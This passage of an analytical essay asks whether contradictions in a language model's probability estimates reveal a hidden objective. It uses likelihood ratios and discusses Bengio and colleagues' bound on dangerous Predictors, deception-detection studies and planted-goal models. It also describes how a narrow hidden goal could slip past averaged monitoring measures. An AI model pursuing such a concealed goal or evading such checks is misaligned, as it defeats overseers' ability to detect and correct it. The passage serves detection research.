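The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the observation changes nothing, however alarming it looks.

Suppose the inspector gives the network a 1 percent chance of having a hidden objective before asking any questions. This figure and those in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

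| What counts as a warning | Chance with an objective | Chance without one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an objective afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any contradiction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.04% |
| An excess over matched controls on the suspect topic | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 9.2% |
| An excess on at least one of 20 topics | 0.81 | 0.64 | 1.26 | 1.26% |

Nearly every network contradicts itself somewhere if an inspector asks enough questions, so the two probabilities in the top row are almost equal, and finding a contradiction is almost no evidence of a hidden objective. Finding none would be more informative because it would cut the probability of a hidden objective to 0.2 percent, but real networks are hardly ever free of contradictions.

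In the middle row, the inspector picks the suspect topic in advance, puts the same questions to comparable networks without a hidden objective, and counts a gap only if it is larger than the gaps in 95 percent of those networks. This sets the false-alarm rate at 0.05. If a hidden objective produces such a gap half the time, finding the gap raises the probability of a hidden objective to about 9 percent. That would justify a closer look, although a hidden objective would still be unlikely.

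An inspector with no particular topic in mind loses most of this advantage. If a network without a hidden objective has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each of 20 topics, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one.

A lower false-alarm rate helps a lot. If an inspector could cut false alarms to 2 percent and still catch half of all objectives, the likelihood ratio would be 25 and the probability of a hidden objective would rise to 20 percent. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes on eight models with planted goals. For each model, it sets a cut-off that at most 2 percent of the model's honest answers on other subjects exceed, then counts how many lies about the planted goal exceed it. But those honest answers come from a model that has a goal, so the test doesn't show how often a model without one would set off the alarm.

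Several excesses could add up to strong evidence if they were independent. Two independent ones, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise the probability of a hidden objective from 1 percent to about 50 percent. The answers to two questions about the same valve are not independent, because one bad estimate of how often such valves fail would distort both.

### Networks with no apparent goal

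The false-alarm rate has to come from networks without a hidden objective. Masked language models are good candidates because their training doesn't favor answers that bring about a particular outcome. The corpus is fixed before training starts, and the loss for each blank depends only on the probability that the network gave to the hidden token, not on what a reader does with an answer.

This does not prove that these networks have no goals. Many of the people who wrote the corpus wanted something from their readers, and Bengio and colleagues argue that training a network to imitate human writing plausibly leads it to imitate human drives. A network might also form an internal goal that its training never rewarded. Somebody could have tampered with the corpus. A developer who chooses among trained versions by how users respond adds a reward for consequences that the loss doesn't contain.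 Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection for the Predictor and assume that nobody has manipulated its data. Having a goal is also a matter of degree, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as resting on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, which all vary in this way.

The baseline requires only examples of contradictions that arise without a goal, not proof that BERT has none. Much simpler models produce such contradictions. The flu model in the section on training had only about 80 weights, and its predictions still conflicted. So BERT's measured gaps give no reason to think it has something like a goal, even if it does.

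### The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues base their case for the Scientist AI Predictor on which networks training is likely to produce, not on detecting contradictions. The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system having reduced people's ability to inspect it or shut it down. A Predictor counts as dangerous, whatever its motives, if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. The Bayesian posterior gives the estimate of this increase.

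The theorem is meant for harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause. To cause such a harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many queries, and the underestimates would have to be consistent with each other and with any cover story that explains them.

Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns are rare at every level of loss. The loss measures how far a Predictor is from the Bayesian posterior, and they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. In their example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. For that to happen, the Predictor would have to let through about 100 harmful replies per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of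 them would be 10^-20000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they give this figure only to show the scale.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes the same point using Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play finds a winning sequence of moves with probability of about 10^-200. Bengio proposes using the negative logarithm of this probability, about 664 bits, to score how agentic a system is.

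The rarity of dangerous networks among untrained ones would be little reassurance if training selected for them. The ban on training signals that depend on an answer's consequences is meant to prevent this. Training can then favor dangerous networks only if they happen to share some feature that the optimizer responds to.

The bound combines these two claims:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

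R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band when the networks have their random initial weights. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share is at most C × R in every band, so it is at most C × R on average. If R were 10^-12 and C were 1,000 (invented figures), the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C were 10^12 with the same R, the bound would equal 1 and rule out nothing. The bound is therefore useful only if C × R is small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice.

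Their appendix gives a geometric reason to expect a small R. Suppose that a network's errors on 10,000 queries form a vector that is equally likely to point in any direction, and that 100 of the queries matter for the harm. On average, these 100 carry 1 percent of the total squared error. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they carry at least 5 percent is below 10^-89. But according to the appendix, this can become much more likely if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

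LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also states that the argument does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

### What baseline incoherence does to the argument

Bengio and colleagues expect some baseline incoherence. The bound still holds, because its proof does not assume that a Predictor's answers fit one joint distribution, but the incoherence weakens some of the reasons for thinking that the two factors are small.

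One of those reasons is that training penalizes contradictions, but the average penalty can be small. If the honest answer about the leak is 0.22 and the network gives 0.02, the expected extra loss on that query is 0.35 nats. Suppose that honest networks average 0.01 nats of excess loss per query, and that a dangerous one also lies like this on one query in 1,000. Its average rises to 0.01035 nats, the same as that of an honest network with slightly larger ordinary errors.

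Ordinary networks also contradict themselves, as o1-mini did on reworded questions. The penalty therefore raises the loss for coordinated lies but does not distinguish networks that tell them from networks that are merely inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues do not need that distinction, because R covers dangerous networks at every level of loss. They also require training to give safety-related queries a minimum weight, which would further raise the loss for such lies.

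A more serious difficulty is that a neural network's errors are not independent. All its answers come from the same weights, so one fault can shift thousands of them. If a separate fault decided all 100 replies to each user, the chatbot calculation would give 10^-200 instead of 10^-20000. If one fault decided all 10,000 replies, it would give 1 percent.

Label smoothing could cause such a fault without any goal. Suppose that the true probability of harm is 0.001 if the system releases an answer and 0.0001 if it withholds the answer, a difference of 2.30 in log-odds. Mild label smoothing might move each estimate one-hundredth of the way to 0.5. The estimates would then be 0.0060 and 0.0051, and the difference would fall to 0.16. Both estimates of harm have risen, but a guardrail that blocks answers when the difference exceeds 1 would now let this one through. The error adds only about 0.003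 nats to the loss on the question about releasing the answer.

This fault is an honest error, but its effects are coordinated. Since the definition of a dangerous Predictor depends only on effects, a network with the fault could count as dangerous if it screened a chatbot that tended to give harmful replies. R has to include such networks, and a fault this simple may not be rare. A low threshold would help, and Bengio and colleagues recommend choosing it conservatively to allow for estimation error. In this example, any threshold below 0.16 would still block the answer.

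Bengio and colleagues propose testing their claim that R is small by training many networks from independent random starts, grouping them into narrow bands of loss, and searching each band for dangerous ones, for example by red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful behavior). Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not establish it. If 1,000 networks included no dangerous one, the usual statistical rule would put the true share below about 0.3 percent, a limit far above one in a billion. For C, they suggest checking whether features the optimizer can detect, such as gradients and curvature, predict which networks in a band are dangerous by some proxy measure.

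Researchers could run an easier test on the same set of networks, using ordinary errors, by checking whether a network that underestimates one harm tends to underestimate unrelated harms too. A strong correlation would mean that far fewer than 10,000 independent errors could turn an ordinary network into a dangerous one.

### Four possible signatures of a goal

If a contradiction alone is weak evidence, some feature of it might be stronger evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Excitement about the apes faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his sessions with the chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that claims about scheming need a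 null hypothesis and control conditions. For a contradiction between a model's conditional probabilities, the null hypothesis is that approximation error produced it.

The simplest possible sign of a hidden objective is a gap larger than the baseline. But gaps also grow when the text is unusual, when the question has several linked parts, or when a model has had narrow fine-tuning. Researchers can measure how much gaps vary by chance by retraining the same design on the same data from several random seeds. This control can't reliably distinguish a fault that comes from the data from an objective learned from the data, because the fault appears in every seed and the objective might too.

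Kim suggests dividing each order gap by the combined size of its four log-probabilities when comparing models, and the same correction would help when comparing rare text with common text. The measuring procedure also needs to be checked on a case where the answer is known. Taguchi uses a system with only 4,096 possible sequences and two sets of conditionals, one taken from a known joint distribution and one built to fit none. Any measure of incoherence should give zero for the first set.

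Errors that are always in the same direction look more like the result of a purpose. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* argues for this reading most directly. It gives 16 models lists of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" and asks whether one person can reach another through the chain, which sometimes has a missing link. One score measures whether a model does better on complete chains or on broken ones. Another measures how often it gets a long broken chain wrong but a shorter question about the same missing link right. The paper treats high values of both scores together, but not of either alone, as strong evidence of deception. The two scores rose together as the lists grew longer, and their correlation across models was above 0.69.

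A model that overlooks missing links in long lists would have high direction and contradiction scores. Suppose it says yes to every complete chain and overlooks a missing link 60 percent of the time. Its direction score is log(1 / 0.4) = 0.92. If it always answers the shorter question correctly, its contradiction score is 0.6. The paper's reversed questions would change neither score. Because the same error raises both scores, the contradiction score adds little evidence to the direction score.

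The paper also tests two models with a prompt in which the user is sure that a path exists, which gives the models a known incentive to agree. Their answers shifted toward asserting a path, but their contradiction scores barely changed and depended mainly on the difficulty of the problem, as measured by the length of the list.

Other causes that involve no hidden objective also push errors consistently in one direction. These include a training format that favors one reading order (as the off-center medians in *CONTESTS* suggest), a bias that pulls probabilities toward 0.5, and the rule for choosing which blank to fill.

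We can distinguish these causes from a hidden objective by using questions on which the objective would require errors in opposite directions. A pull toward 0.5 raises small probabilities whatever the subject. An objective that favors the plant would lower the model's probability of a leak but raise its probability that closing the plant would cause a power shortage, even if both probabilities are small.

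An example from Bengio and colleagues suggests a sharper test. A number moves up or down one step at a time, and the Predictor's published forecast influences each step. They prove that if the Predictor is neutral between mirror-image outcomes, any pull it exerts toward +5 comes with an equal pull toward −5, so it cannot steer the number toward 5 from both sides. A reading order would not easily explain errors that push a price up when it is below some arbitrary level and down when it is above. The test cannot rule out steering toward the point of symmetry, here zero, and Bengio and colleagues describe neutrality as a design specification, not a practical test of a finished network.

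Contradictions might also cluster on high-stakes topics simply because disasters are unlikely and people write about them less often than about ordinary events. To control for this, the inspector can compare questions that match in structure, rarity and probability and differ only in the stakes. The inspector could ask about the same valve at another plant, or about an equally rare failure that would do no damage. If the answers change only when the question names the suspect plant, rarity cannot be the reason. The plant's reputation for safety in the training text could still explain the change, so the control works best with invented plants whose records the inspector supplies.

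Coordination across many queries comes closest to the pattern in the safety argument, but a false belief can also produce it without a hidden objective. A network that has wrongly learned that the plant recently replaced its valves will underestimate leaks, repairs and the need for inspections, with few contradictions among its estimates. The inspector can test for this by adding a record that shows the valves are 30 years old. If the cause is a mistaken belief, all the related estimates should rise, whereas an objective would tend to keep them low despite the evidence. Errors can also persist without an objective, since the language models tested by Imran and colleagues changed their odds less than Bayes' theorem implies.

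Experiments on models with planted objectives would measure how often each signature appears when a goal is present. These models should be compared with models trained to hold a false belief on the same topic, using the same kind and amount of training. Without such experiments, the 0.5 in the table is a guess. Planted objectives may also differ from ones that arise on their own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that developers can easily condition a model to output false statements, for instance after a trigger, that have little to do with its beliefs. A conditioned response of this kind might look nothing like a concealed goal.

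### Contradictions as evidence against a goal

Contradictions can also be evidence against a hidden objective. A system that pursues one goal over many decisions needs those decisions to fit together, and conflicting probabilities would lead it to undo some of its own work.

Hägele and colleagues make the best case that inconsistency reflects noise rather than a hidden objective, although they measure variation between runs, not incompatible probabilities. They argue that a language model is not an optimizer by default, so training must make it one before it can pursue any goal consistently. When they trained small networks to imitate an optimizer moving step by step toward a target, the larger networks made smaller errors, but random variation accounted for a larger share of the error. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in almost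 every run, so it does not appear to have a stable view of its own shutdown or a settled plan to prevent it.

The survey evidence is weaker. One group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by incoherence. The ones that ranked higher on intelligence also ranked higher on incoherence. These rankings are impressions, and people may notice more inconsistency in anything complicated.

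A network can pursue a narrow goal without being globally coherent. For example, it can mislead people about one plant and be erratic about everything else. The geometric argument of Bengio and colleagues also assumes this, since it requires only a small number of errors to be coordinated and allows the network's other answers to be wrong in any way.

Measures that average over many questions can therefore miss a narrow goal. Suppose a model's average error on 1,000 questions is 0.10, and 90 percent of that error is variation between runs. If a hidden objective then adds 0.25 of consistent error on each of ten questions, the share of variation falls only to 88 percent, and the model still seems to fail at random.

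The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the contradictions count for or against a hidden goal. Suppose the inspector's 1 percent prior is split evenly between a strong unified goal and a narrow one, and the network contradicts itself badly on ordinary topics. If the chance of such contradictions is 0.5 under a unified goal and 0.95 under a narrow goal or none, the probability of a unified goal falls from 0.5 to 0.26 percent, while that of a narrow goal stays at about 0.5 percent. Consistent answers would not rule out a narrow goal either, because a coherent model can still be biased. If the network also gave suitably low figures for valve failures and for leaks from sound valves, its answers would fit one joint distribution and still mislead the inspector.
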